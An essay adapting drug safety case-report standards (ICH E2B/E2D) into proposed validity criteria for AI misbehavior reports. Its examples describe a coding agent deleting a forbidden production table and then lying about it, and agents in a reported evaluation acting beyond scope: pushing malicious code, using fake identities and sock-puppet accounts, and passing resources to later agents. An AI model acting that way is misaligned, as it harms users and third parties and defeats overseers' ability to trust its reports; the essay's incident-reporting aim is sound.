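# Minimum criteria for a valid AI misbehavior report, modelled on the ICH E2B drug safety case report

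## What makes a drug safety report a valid case

An individual case safety report, or ICSR, is the standard record that something untoward happened to one patient who took a medicine. Regulators accept a report only if it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse event. Specialists call a report "valid" if it has all four, but it can still be mistaken or lack most of what a doctor would want to know.

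People also report that AI systems misbehave, meaning that a system acted against its instructions, its developer's stated policy or its user's evident intent. There is no internationally agreed test for deciding which of these reports count as valid cases. Drug regulators have such a test, which they built for a similar problem. They receive reports from strangers about widely used products. Many of the reports contain little detail, a few matter a great deal, and nobody can tell which are which when they arrive.

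### Why regulators collect single cases

By the time regulators approve a medicine, investigators have tested it on only a relatively small number of selected patients, under close supervision and for a limited time, according to *Pharmacovigilance*, an overview from the European Medicines Agency.

Trials can miss rare harms because they include too few patients. *Benefit-risk of medicines post approval*, a EUPATI course text for patients, explains that a side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 2,000 people, and that investigators would need about 30,000 to observe one case. If each patient independently has probability p of the reaction, the chance that a trial of n patients contains no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). For p = 1/10,000, that chance is 82% with 2,000 patients and 5% with 30,000. Even then, a single case among 30,000 people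 could easily be mistaken for coincidence.

Thalidomide is the standard example of what happens when nobody monitors medicines for harm. Companies sold it mainly as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness, though nobody had tested it for that use. Close to 10,000 babies were born with deformities or other problems. EUPATI traces the practice of monitoring medicines, called pharmacovigilance, to that disaster.

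Regulators keep collecting evidence after approval, and much of it arrives as single reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients. A few reports can be enough to prompt action. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the antibiotic linezolid in 2000 and within four months had four reports of a serious bone marrow condition. It revised the label to warn of the risk and recommend monitoring. In 1998, reports of severe and often fatal liver injury led to the withdrawal of the painkiller bromfenac months after its approval. Both examples come from FDA's *The Public’s Stake in Adverse Event Reporting*, a page that encourages people to report, so they show what a few reports can do at best.

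The FDA sees good reason to suspect the drug when an event is very uncommon, unanticipated and follows soon after the first dose. It is much harder to tell whether a drug caused a heart attack in an elderly patient, because elderly patients have heart attacks anyway.

### What ICH, E2D and E2B each do

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) is the body in which drug regulators and industry agree on common technical guidelines. Two of them govern the single case report. E2D defines what counts as a reportable case once a drug is on the market and how a company should handle it. E2B fixes the data elements and the electronic format in which one organisation transmits the case to another. (Related guidelines, E2A and E2C, deal with safety data before approval and with periodic summaries.)

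The "R" numbers count revisions. ICH adopted the current E2D text, *Post-Approval Safety Data* (2025), known as E2D(R1), on 15 September 2025. The European edition, EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect on 18 March 2026. In the United States, FDA's *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026), announced on 6 March 2026, replaced guidance from 2003 and clarified how companies should treat newer sources such as social media and market research.

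E2B is now in its third revision, E2B(R3), which dates to 2013 according to ICH's training slides (2025). Adoption has been slow. Under FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026), companies that use the agency's electronic gateway did not have to send their post-approval reports in that format until 1 October 2026.

### The four criteria

Under E2D(R1), a report is eligible for submission to any regulator if it has at least:

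- one adverse event or adverse drug reaction, or one "other observation"
- one suspect or interacting medicinal product
- an identifiable patient
- one identifiable reporter

"Other observation" covers occurrences worth recording even when nobody fell ill, such as overdose, misuse, medication error, off-label use and a drug having no effect. An "interacting" product is one the reporter suspects of acting together with another drug, a food or some other compound. ICH treats every interacting product as a suspect.

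A report can be valid without an identifiable patient in one situation. Suppose a nurse notices that a syringe holds the wrong drug and stops before using it. A report of this near miss cannot identify a patient because the error never reached one. Some regions still require the report, and there the other three criteria are sufficient under the guideline as EMA published it.

ICH's implementation guide for E2B calls such a report "valid". The requirements are easy to meet, since a single data element such as the patient's age or sex is enough to make the patient identifiable (ICH, 2013). If a pharmacist rings a drug company about a woman in her sixties who came out in a rash a week after starting its new tablet, that call supplies all four elements. The report is valid even though the pharmacist has not given the dose or the woman's medical history, and does not know whether she changed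 her soap the same week.

A caller might tell a company only that he has heard its tablet gives people rashes. The company then knows the product and roughly what the event was, but it has no particular patient, and the caller saw nothing first-hand. Under E2D(R1) this is still a case, because a case is any information that a company or regulator receives about an adverse event or other observation. It is not yet an individual case safety report (ICSR) that the company may submit, but the company should not discard it. ICH asks for "due diligence" in collecting the missing information. If the company traces an affected patient and her pharmacist, the case becomes valid, and the reporting deadline starts, on the day the company has enough information to see that all four criteria are met.

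A company does not always have to submit a valid report, or submit it at once. Regional and local rules determine which valid reports it must submit, and they generally reserve expedited reporting for reactions that are both serious and unexpected. A mild rash already listed on the product label would normally not qualify for it. A designer who confuses whether a report is valid with whether it must be submitted will be tempted to make the validity criteria stricter to reduce the workload.

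### Suspicion without proof

ICH defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence in a patient exposed to a medicinal product, whether or not the product caused it. An adverse drug reaction is a harmful and unintended response to the product, where a causal link is "at least a reasonable possibility". The woman's rash is an adverse event as soon as it appears, and it becomes a suspected reaction when somebody has reason to suspect the tablet caused it.

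Official sources define a reaction slightly differently. In FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data*, Gerald Dal Pan, who directs the agency's drug surveillance office, describes a reaction as an event that the drug caused. This is a convenient simplification for the public, but it is stricter than ICH's definition. A company that waited for proof that the drug caused the event would submit almost nothing, since one report can seldom establish this.

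ICH gets round the difficulty with a presumption about spontaneous reports, which health professionals or consumers send directly, outside any organised collection of data. An event reported this way meets the definition of a reaction for regulatory purposes even if the reporter does not know or state its relationship to the drug. ICH does not defend this rule at length, but the reasons are easy to infer. A pharmacist who rings the manufacturer about a rash already suspects the drug. And if companies could reject reports because nobody had asserted a cause, each company would be the first to judge whether its own product was responsible.

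The presumption does not apply when a company actively collects reports, as in a patient registry or support programme. Staff there record all sorts of ailments among people taking the drug, so a record alone does not mean anyone suspects the drug. EMA calls these reports solicited. Each needs a causality assessment, and the company should submit the report only if the reporter or the company finds a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. Similarly, a company should not report a case from a published article if the author explicitly rules out a link between the drug and the event.

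Admitting a report does not establish that the drug caused the event, and FDA warns readers of its data about this. It also warns that nobody has verified the information in the reports, and that publicity and time on the market affect how many come in. Its reviewers still have to remove duplicates, apply a uniform case definition and weigh other explanations, such as the illness for which the patient took the drug. FDA does not regard a high number of reports as a safety concern in itself. It looks for evidence of an association that suggests the drug is the cause, and it often needs other sources of data to find one.

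A low bar for accepting reports therefore works only if reviewers examine them carefully afterwards. Otherwise, the regulator would only collect anecdotes. But a regulator that required proof at the outset might have rejected the first four linezolid reports and lost its reason to investigate further.

### Where reports about AI come from

Reports of AI misbehavior reach the public by several routes. A user sees a coding assistant delete files it was told to leave alone, and complains through a feedback button or posts a screenshot. Outside researchers probe a model and publish what they find. Developers describe unwanted behavior in system cards, the documents they release with a new model to explain how they tested it. After a serious failure, the company or an outside investigator may reconstruct events from the logs.

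In drug terms, the user's complaint is spontaneous, while the researchers' findings and most of a system card are solicited. No regulator has drawn this parallel, so it is only a proposal. A user who complains has encountered something unwelcome in ordinary use, so the complaint can be presumed to imply suspicion of the system. A tester who builds a scenario to elicit deception from a model will sometimes succeed, so a report of the result should include a judgement of how far the scenario produced the behavior. The two kinds of report also tend to lack different facts. Users can usually quote what the system did but often cannot name the exact version. Developers can look up the version and the logs, but they choose how much of either to publish.

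*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest official argument for bringing such reports into one system. Written after Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024, it recommends adverse event reporting as one element of that policy. The government would run the system, collecting mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. Whoever builds it must decide which events to report, what information to give about them, who reports, and who receives the results.

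Their main argument, which would be familiar to a drug regulator, is that a reporting system can reveal harms nobody thought to list in advance. It can also prompt companies to fix a fault before it causes an expensive accident, and it gives government and industry a common set of facts. They expect it to cost less than other kinds of regulation because a company bears the burden only when something has gone wrong.

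FDA used to run seven databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, foods and other products, which took in about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to operate, or roughly six dollars a report. That figure presumably leaves out most of the pay of the people who read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate of billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. They argue that the benefits probably far exceed this cost, but the evidence comes from fields other than AI, chiefly cybersecurity, aviation and public health. They also concede that people under-report even where the law requires reports, as with reactions to vaccines.

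The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses a machine learning model to gather incidents from news coverage. It reaches a wide audience but depends mostly on what journalists choose to write about, and they will rarely cover errors that were caught or strange episodes that hurt nobody.

In the California proposal, Bommasani and colleagues want criteria broad enough to catch unforeseen risks, but they also advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because over-inclusive schemes in other fields have buried useful reports among irrelevant ones. The drug rules handle the same conflict by defining an event about as broadly as possible, then narrowing what gets reported. They do this through four criteria that a clerk can check without medical training, and through regional rules about what must be sent and how fast. On this point the drug model looks better than a short list of approved harms,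 which would exclude the unforeseen risks that the system exists to find. However, its broad definition is workable partly because a patient and a product set the bounds of each case.

An AI case has no such ready outline. When an agent deletes a database, there may be no injured person to identify by age or sex, and the developer may have replaced the model by the next morning. Bommasani and colleagues leave the contents of the form to whoever sets up the reporting system, so they don't settle what a report of AI misbehavior must contain to count as valid.

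## How an E2B(R3) record is laid out

The four criteria determine whether a company has a valid case. E2B(R3) then gives each fact about the case a fixed place, so that a regulator's software can read a record that other software produced. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E2B (R3) on electronic transmission of individual case safety reports* (2013), the European edition of the implementation guide, divides the data elements into six lettered sections. Section C holds administrative information, and sections D to H hold the case itself. An outer wrapper, lettered N, carries routing information that the receiver does not usually keep.

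The format has room for a very full report, but ICH expects most senders to be missing some details. A few elements in each section matter far more than the rest.

### Section C: the report and the people behind it

C.1 identifies the report. C.1.3, the type of report, records whether the information arose spontaneously, in a study, or in some other way. A reader needs this single digit to know whether to presume that the reporter suspects the drug. C.1.4 is the date the first sender had information from the reporter that met all four criteria, and C.1.5 is the date of the latest information. C.1 also has fields for identifiers, links to related reports, and the cancellation of a report that proves wrong.

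Section C.2 records who supplied the facts. Its main elements are the reporter's country and qualification (physician, pharmacist, other health professional, lawyer, or consumer). If several people contributed, the sender flags the one who first reported the facts, and that person's country determines whether a regulator treats the case as domestic or foreign.

C.3 names the sender, the organisation that records the case and passes it on. Cases often pass from a company to a regulator and then to another company, and people can easily mistake the last sender for a witness. ICH (2025) therefore requires, in its questions and answers on the format, that each later sender keep the original reporter as the source. If a regulator forwards a case with no information about the original reporter, the regulator is listed in C.2 as the source, with its qualification marked unknown.

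C.4 and C.5 are optional. C.4 gives the reference if the case comes from a published article, and C.5 gives the study's name, number and type if it comes from a study.

### Sections D to F: the patient, the events and the tests

Section D describes one patient. The name or initials (D.1), age (D.2) and sex (D.5) are evidence that a particular patient exists. The sender gives the age in one form, from an exact date of birth to a word such as "elderly", and should choose the most precise form that privacy rules allow. The rest of D covers medical history, drugs the patient had already stopped taking and, if the patient died, the cause of death. A reviewer uses these to check whether something other than the suspect drug could explain the event.

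Section E records each event in the reporter's own words (E.i.1), along with a coded term for it (E.i.2), its seriousness (E.i.3.2) and its outcome (E.i.7). An event is serious if it meets any of six criteria: death, threat to life, hospital admission or a longer stay, disability, birth defect, or another medically important condition. E2B(R3) moved seriousness from the whole case to the individual event, so a mild rash reported alongside a heart attack is no longer marked as serious.

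Section F holds the name, date and result of each test, and the normal range if the laboratory gives one. ICH asks for negative results as well as positive ones. For example, if a patient's liver fails and doctors suspect a drug, a negative blood test for viral hepatitis rules out viral hepatitis as the cause. Many reports have no tests, in which case the sender can omit Section F.

### Section G: the drugs, and how they connect to the events

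Section G lists the drugs the patient took and the part each may have played in the event. The first field, G.k.1, classifies each drug as suspect, interacting or "concomitant", which means that the patient was taking it at the time but no one suspects it of contributing to the event. The sender must base this classification on what the reporter stated or implied, which makes it harder for a company to reclassify its own product as concomitant. G.k.2 gives the product's name, G.k.4 the dose and dates (and the batch number, if the reporter has it), and G.k.8 what the patient or doctor did with the drug because of the event. Medicines used to treat the reaction do not belong in Section G.

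The lowercase letters in these element numbers are counters. E.i stands for any event, so the first event goes into E.1 and the second into E.2. G.k stands for any drug, and r marks other blocks that can repeat. A record has exactly one case identification, sender, patient and narrative section, and at least one reporter, event and drug. The four criteria are built into the layout because the patient, reporter, event and drug sections are all mandatory.

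Blocks can also contain other blocks. In ICH's example, an invented patient takes a drug named "QuitSmoking" at three increasing doses in January and then has nightmares. The record has one drug block containing three dosage blocks. Two suspect doses of the same vaccine product share a drug block, while suspect doses of different products go in separate blocks.

Repetition creates a problem that a flat form does not have. If a patient took two drugs and had two events, a reader needs to know which drug the reporter blames for which event. The answer goes into a matrix, G.k.9.i. Each event gets an internal number, and each drug block refers to the events by those numbers. With n drugs and m events there are n × m possible pairs, and a sender can record for any of them:

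- an assessment of whether the drug caused the event
- the time from the first dose to the start of the event
- the time from the last dose to the start of the event
- whether the event recurred when the patient took the drug again

The assessment can repeat, so a pharmacist's opinion and the company's can stand side by side even if they disagree.

The action taken with the drug is recorded outside the matrix, and each drug can have only one. In the QuitSmoking example, the first report gives the action as "drug withdrawn". The patient later takes the drug again and the nightmares return, but nobody knows what was done with the drug after that, so the action in the follow-up report becomes "unknown". A reader can still work out the earlier withdrawal from the dosage dates, as ICH intends, but a dated list of actions would have been clearer.

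A form for AI misbehavior will also need to allow several events and several products in one case. Suppose a coding agent deletes a folder and then tells its user that the folder is intact. The case contains two events, and the false assurance may well worry a reviewer more than the deletion. If the agent was also using a third-party file tool, the reviewer will want to link the deletion to the tool and the false assurance to the model. A form with one box for the event and one for the product couldn't record those links.

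### Section H, and why codes need text beside them

Section H is for explaining how the facts fit together and what the reporter and sender make of them. H.1 is a narrative of the event, its treatment and its outcome, H.2 holds the reporter's comments and H.4 holds the sender's. In E2B(R3), ICH raised the limits on these comments from 500 characters for the reporter and 2,000 for the sender to 20,000 for each, and also allowed senders to embed documents in the record.

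ICH wants senders to use structured fields wherever they can and free text only for the rest. Senders code events using MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, a list of standard medical terms with numeric codes. They choose the term closest to the reporter's description from the dictionary's most specific level, and use only one version of the dictionary in each record.

Codes let a regulator find every report of a rash among millions, whatever language people wrote in. But coding takes judgement, and the coder usually did not see the patient. E2B(R3) therefore has room for the reporter's original phrase, up to 250 characters, in the original language and in English translation. If a coder files "my skin was on fire" under burns, a later reader can spot the error. The coded term is mandatory and the original phrase is optional. The reverse seems better for a field like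 AI, where nobody has settled on the terms yet.

### What a report needs besides the four criteria

A valid case is not yet a report that an office can process. ICH also asks for eight administrative items:

- the sender's own identifier for the report (C.1.1)
- the type of report (C.1.3)
- the date of the most recent information (C.1.5)
- whether the case meets the sender's local rules for expedited reporting (C.1.7)
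- a worldwide unique identifier (C.1.8)
- the reporter's country (C.2.r.3)
- the name of the sender's organisation (C.3.2)
- the type of study, if the report comes from one (C.5.4)

Unlike the criteria, which concern what happened to the patient, these items concern how the file is handled. The reporter rarely has to think about them, since a pharmacist can state her country and the company can supply the rest from its own records. If the company fails to assign an identifier, the case is still valid and the reporting deadline still applies.

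The European Medicines Agency's edition also requires elements beyond these eight, including the date the sender created the record, the coded term for each event and each event's outcome. A sender who does not know the outcome can meet the requirement by entering the code for "unknown".

The same division of labour would suit AI reports. A user who has just watched an agent delete her files should not have to invent a case number or decide which regulator's deadline applies. A form that asks users for these details will lose reports, including useful ones.

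### Saying why a field is empty

An empty field is ambiguous. A patient's medical history may be missing because she has none, because nobody asked, or because a privacy law forbids the company to send it. E2B(R3) has coded entries, called "null flavors", that give the reason for a gap. The earlier version did not have them.

| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NI | No information | The reader can infer nothing from the gap |
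| MSK | Masked | The sender has the information but is withholding it, for privacy or another reason |
| UNK | Unknown | There is an answer, but the sender does not know it |
| ASKU | Asked but unknown | Somebody asked and got no answer, for instance because the patient did not know |
| NASK | Not asked | Nobody asked |
| NA | Not applicable | The question does not apply to this case |

Two further codes, for negative and positive infinity, apply only to test results that are open at one end. For example, a result of "more than 10" becomes a range from 10 to positive infinity.

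These distinctions help whoever follows up the case. A phone call may fill in a field coded NASK but would probably be wasted on one coded ASKU, while MSK means that the information exists and that there may be another way to get it. The European Medicines Agency's edition includes a warning that the MSK code can itself breach confidentiality, because it reveals that there is something to hide.

Senders cannot use these codes freely. If an optional element has no information, the sender normally leaves it out. If a mandatory element has none, it must still appear, with a null value that the element accepts. ICH allows only the values listed for each element, and its questions and answers override the 2013 guide where the two differ. They differ in several places that a designer could easily get wrong:

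- **Patient's name or initials (D.1).** The guide lists only MSK. ICH now also accepts ASKU, NASK and UNK.
- **Last menstrual period (D.6).** Only MSK is acceptable. The guide's own example for NA is the last menstrual period of a male patient, so its example breaks the rule.
- **Name of a past drug (D.8.r.1).** The guide makes this element mandatory and accepts only NA. ICH now also accepts UNK, and a sender who knows nothing of past drugs can skip the whole block.
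- **Reporter's country (C.2.r.3).** The guide has an exception that lets the sender use a null value for the main reporter if the record gives the country where the event occurred. ICH has withdrawn it, so that reporter's country must be a real one.
- **Seriousness (E.i.3.2).** Each of the six criteria must appear for every event, as either "true" or NI. "False" is not an option.

The seriousness rule is a poor model for AI misbehavior reports. A sender enters NI both when the event was not serious and when nobody knows whether it was, so a reader cannot tell the two cases apart from these six elements. Another element, E.i.3.1, can record that an event was not serious, but it is optional. A form for AI misbehavior should let people answer "no" when an event was not serious.

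A null value can satisfy the format without satisfying the four criteria. If every element in section D were UNK (unknown), the software might accept the file, but there would be no identifiable patient. However, ICH counts an element marked MSK (masked) towards the criterion, because the sender knows who the patient is and is only withholding the information.

### A worked case

For example, the pharmacist from the previous section phones from France on 3 March 2026 to tell a company about a woman in her sixties who started its tablet, here named Newtab, on 16 February. The woman developed a rash on 23 February, which cleared after she stopped taking the tablet. She has also felt dizzy since 25 February, and she has taken another medicine, Oldtab, for years. The pharmacist blames Newtab for the rash but has no opinion on whether it caused the dizziness. She gives the woman's initials, which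 the company may not pass on.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| C.1.3 Type of report | 1 (spontaneous) |
| C.1.5 Date of latest information | 20260303 |
| C.2.1.4 Reporter's qualification | 2 (pharmacist) |
| D.1 Patient's name or initials | MSK |
| D.2.2 Age when the event began | 7 decades |
| D.5 Sex | 2 (female) |
| E.1.1 First event, in the reporter's words | "itchy red rash" |
| E.2.1 Second event, in the reporter's words | "dizzy when she stands up" |
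| G.1 First drug | Newtab, suspect |
| G.1.8 Action taken with Newtab | Drug withdrawn |
| G.1.9.1 Newtab and the rash | Began 7 days after first dose; reporter suspects a link |
| G.2 Second drug | Oldtab, concomitant |
| H.1 Narrative | The story above, in a few sentences |

The age looks odd because ICH counts a person in her sixties as being in her seventh decade. The matrix could hold four pairs, but the pharmacist has assessed only one. The company can leave the other three without an assessment from her and add its own if it has one.

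These entries more than meet the four criteria. To send the record, the company adds its own identifier for the case, such as FR-EXAMPLECO-00417, and also uses it as the worldwide identifier because nobody has sent the case before. It enters France as the reporter's country and its own name as the sender's organisation, and marks the case as not expedited. The study type does not apply because there is no study.

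The company must also find a MedDRA code for each event and enter the outcomes, "recovered" for the rash and "not recovered" for the dizziness. Neither event was serious, so the record contains twelve NI entries, six for each event. The pharmacist did not mention any tests, so section F is absent.

### What would take each section's place

Most of E2B(R3) carries over to AI fairly easily, since any report has a source, a sender, a date and an account of what happened. The patient is harder to adapt. Every event in a drug record happened to one patient, so the patient determines which events belong to the case. An AI case needs something that does this even when nobody was harmed. The proposed equivalent is the episode, one bounded stretch of an AI system's activity, such as a conversation or an agent run. Anyone the behavior harmed would be listed among the episode's consequences.

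The AI system and its configuration take the place of the drug. The configuration is everything besides the model that shaped the system's behavior, such as the system prompt, tools and permissions. The correspondence is loose in one respect, because an adverse drug event happens in the patient's body, whereas misbehavior is something the AI system itself does. The event section therefore has to describe both the behavior and its consequences. Everything in the right-hand column below is a proposal.

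| E2B(R3) section | Function in a drug report | Proposed AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| C.1 Case identification | Identifies the report, its type and its dates | The same, with types for user complaints, tests and investigations |
| C.2 Reporter | Names the source of the facts | The person who saw the behavior or its results |
| C.3 Sender | Names the organisation that passes the case on | A developer, deployer or reporting centre |
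| C.4 Literature | Cites a published case | An article, system card or public post |
| C.5 Study | Identifies the study that produced the case | The evaluation that produced the behavior |
| D Patient | Sets the limits of the case and gives background | The episode and its deployment context |
| E Events | Describes what happened, how serious it was and how it ended | The behavior and its consequences |
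| F Tests | Gives findings that confirm or exclude a cause | Prompts, transcripts, logs and checks on them |
| G Drugs | Identifies each product, its role and its dose | The model version and configuration |
| G.k.9.i Matrix | Links each drug to each event | Links from each component to each behavior, with rerun results |
| H Narrative | Tells the story and records opinions | The same, with comments from the reporter and the developer |

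## Decide what one case is and who observed it

A drug company has to identify the patient and the reporter because doing so helps it avoid counting one case twice, gives it some assurance that the report is authentic, and lets it go back for more information. In EMA's edition of E2D(R1), "identifiable" means only that the company has verified that the patient and the reporter exist, which it can often do without learning either name.

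Whatever takes the patient's place in an AI report has to serve the same purposes.

### How little it takes to identify someone

A patient counts as identifiable if the report gives at least one descriptor, such as an age, an age group like "adolescent", a sex or a hospital number. A headcount is not enough, because the company cannot connect the reaction to any one patient. If a caller says that "a few patients" or even "twenty patients" had a reaction, the company should ask about them before it creates a case.

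The reporter criterion is just as easy to meet. A name, an address or a qualification such as "pharmacist" is sufficient, and a reporter can stay anonymous as long as the company knows that the person exists. However, the reporter must have experienced the event or know about it first-hand. ICH treats second-hand reports as incomplete and wants companies to try to verify that the patient and reporter exist. The patient can also be the reporter, according to the European Medicines Agency's edition of the E2B guide, so a man who calls about his own rash meets both the patient and reporter criteria.

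A username alone does not show that a real person is behind an online account. The company should try to obtain at least one identifying detail.

These tests help more with establishing authenticity than with the other two purposes. "Female" describes half the population, so it helps identify a duplicate only when combined with the drug, the event and the dates. An AI form can be equally lenient about any single detail.

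### An agent deletes a table

An invented example illustrates the choices. On 9 September 2026, an engineer at a small online shop asks a coding agent called Fixit to tidy up the shop's test database. She tells it to leave the production database alone because it holds the live orders. Fixit works for twenty minutes, during which it deletes the orders table from the production database.

A colleague notices that the orders are missing. The engineer asks Fixit, in the same conversation, whether it touched the production database, and it says it did not. The colleague restores the table from the previous night's backup, but the shop has lost the orders that 37 customers placed that morning.

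The story is plausible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the accidental deletion of all of a company's code among the harms that general-purpose AI systems have already caused.

### Three candidates for the unit

The obvious replacement for the patient is **the person or organisation affected**. This helps establish authenticity, because the shop exists and can show the gap in its records, but it creates duplicates that are hard to detect. One command affected the shop and 37 customers, which makes 38 cases if each affected party has its own. A reporting centre that heard from six of the customers might not realise that the same command had affected them all. Following up with them would not help much, since they know only that their parcels never came.

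Another candidate is **the model instance**, a single running copy of the model. Although the model is what misbehaved, it is the counterpart of the drug, so one running copy is closer to a single tablet than to a patient. The engineer also cannot tell which copy she was using. A provider can serve many users from one copy or move a conversation between copies, and an agent can start further copies to help with its task. Two people reporting the same deletion therefore could not use the instance to establish that their reports describe the same event.

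**The episode** is a better unit for a case. The engineer and her colleague would both give roughly the same time, product and task, so a clerk could match their reports. An episode usually leaves traces that someone can check, such as a transcript, a database log or a billing record. An investigator would also know where to look for more information, even if nobody was hurt.

By analogy with the patient's age or sex, any one of these details should be enough to make an episode identifiable:

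- a conversation, session or run number
- a date, even an approximate one
- the task the system was working on
- a passage from the transcript

The detail has to point to one particular stretch of activity. "Fixit deleted a table last Wednesday" meets this requirement, but "Fixit keeps deleting people's tables" does not, just as "a few patients" does not identify a particular patient in a drug safety report.

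The form also needs a rule for where an episode ends. A workable rule is that an episode covers one task, from the instruction that starts it until the system has stopped work on it and answered any questions about it in the same conversation. Any agents the system starts for that task belong to the same episode. Fixit's deletion and its denial are therefore two events in one case, just as one patient can have a rash and dizziness. If the engineer had asked in a new conversation the next day, the false answer would belong to a second episode. This distinction matters to an investigator because Fixit might have had no record in the new conversation of what it did.

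### How the count changes with the unit

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, had to count misbehavior in its own tests. It was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents try to solve a hacking challenge, and ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

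According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has not found any resulting real-world harm.

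AISI says the 19 actions "were not separate incidents", because most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the whole affair as a single incident, *Incident 1633* (2026), with four published reports attached.

Counting the people affected gives another answer. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a blog post, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that traces the worst sequence over 34.5 hours. The agent emailed both of the project's maintainers under false identities, and a suspicious outsider tested its code. That makes at least three people, not counting anyone who only read the agent's posts.

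| Unit | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned action | 19 |
| Run with at least one unsanctioned action | 10 |
| Model that took such action | 2 |
| The affair as a whole | 1 |
| Person affected in the worst sequence | At least 3 |

Under the rule above, each run is one episode, so AISI would file ten cases containing 19 events in total. This records each event without making one agent's long campaign look like a dozen unrelated failures.

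Counting by run also lets AISI include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. These percentages warrant caution because some agents used material that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In a number of runs, AISI's prompt also misled the agent into believing that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its intended scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behavior is in other settings.

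### The problem of where an episode ends

Unlike patients, episodes have no natural boundaries, so software and convention determine where one ends and the next begins. If each session counted as an episode, a developer that closed sessions every hour could turn the 34.5-hour sequence into 35 cases, and a developer whose agent ran for months in one session could report everything it did as one case. Defining an episode by its task stops developers from splitting it into more cases by closing sessions, but people can still disagree about what counts as one task.

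The more serious objection is that the misbehavior may lie in what agents pass from one episode to another. In AISI's runs, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. A reader who saw only one of the runs would miss much of this. Someone who worries about agents working together might reasonably say that the whole group should count as one case.

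E2B handles a similar problem by linking reports. If a mother develops pre-eclampsia and her baby is born underweight, the sender files a separate report for each of them, enters each report's number in the other's field for linked reports (C.1.10.r), and explains the link in its comments. The same field can connect siblings who were exposed to the same drug, or a cluster of similar reports from one reporter. AISI could link its ten cases this way and explain which agents had used which accounts.

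A user who sees one agent's work will probably not notice its connection to other cases, so linking the records falls mostly to developers and evaluators, who hold the logs. People can only make sense of a limited number of linked records. If one instruction launches several hundred agents, it is better to treat their joint work as one episode and describe the agents within it.

Defining a case by episode therefore leaves the sender more discretion than defining it by patient, as drug safety reports do. This is a drawback, but the alternatives are worse. If a case were defined by the affected party, the sender would have to decide who was affected before it knew whether it had a case. A case defined by model instance would not show the cooperation either.

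### When nobody is harmed

The affected party should not be a minimum criterion. E2D(R1) makes an exception for near misses, such as a wrongly filled syringe that a nurse catches in time. That exception covers one kind of event in medicine, but with AI it would have to cover a large share of the reports worth having, including all ten of AISI's if "affected" meant "harmed".

Suppose the shop had not given Fixit permission to delete production tables. Fixit would have issued the same command, the database would have refused it, and no customer would have lost an order. An investigator would learn nearly as much about Fixit from this episode as from the original one. If a case is defined as one episode, the report meets the criteria without an exception.

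Wei and Heim also count near misses as incidents. They distinguish incidents from hazards, which are conditions of a system, and from situations, in which a hazard meets an outside environment. If a colleague discovers that Fixit has a password for the production database before Fixit has done anything wrong, the shop should fix this, but it is not yet a misbehavior case because no episode of misbehavior has occurred.

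Their definition depends on harm that happened or could have happened, whereas an AI misbehavior report concerns what the system did. If Fixit renames a scratch file after the engineer told it not to, her report should be valid even though it is hard to see what harm could have followed. A clerk can compare an instruction with an action more easily than he can guess at consequences, and the form can record the event's severity elsewhere.

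The form should have a separate field for affected parties, which may hold several entries or none. It should distinguish "none" from "unknown", since an engineer often cannot tell whether anyone used a corrupted file before she repaired it. It should also distinguish being affected from being harmed. The AI Incident Database lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed by the systems in AISI's runs, although its own description reports no real-world harm. A maintainer who received a deceptive email and ignored it was affected, and the form should let a reporter record that without claiming he was harmed.

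### Who can be the reporter

Both people at the shop qualify as reporters. The engineer gave the instruction and read the false denial, and her colleague found the gap in the database. A form should accept information from both, because each knows something the other does not. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, which found that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the Federal Aviation Administration's database and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources.

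In place of "physician" or "pharmacist", the reporter's qualification could be:

- user of the system
- employee of the organisation that deployed it
- employee of its developer
- outside researcher
- other person affected

Any one of these is enough to identify the reporter if the receiver has reason to believe that the person exists. The engineer might fear for her job and ask a reporting centre not to pass on her name. If the centre has spoken to her, it can record "user of the system", mark her name as masked, and accept the report. (Existing AI reporting forms have their own rules on anonymity.)

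The drug rule about usernames matters even more for AI. In the sequence Willison reproduces, the agent used a second GitHub account to vouch for its malicious code, writing "I reviewed the code myself." Anyone counting accounts would have mistaken the second one for an independent witness. A reporting centre could make the same mistake, and an emailed reply to its questions would not prove that the reporter was a separate person, since an agent can send email too. The report would be more convincing if the developer could find the episode in its logs, or if the reporter had spoken to the centre in person.

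Demanding identity documents would probably drive away honest reporters, particularly employees. The centre should check only enough to be satisfied that a person with first-hand knowledge exists.

An AI system should not count as a reporter, even if it files the complaint itself. Its statement is evidence of what happened, and may be very good evidence, but a person needs to check it, as Fixit's denial shows. That person can be the reporter.

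### Reports from use and reports from tests

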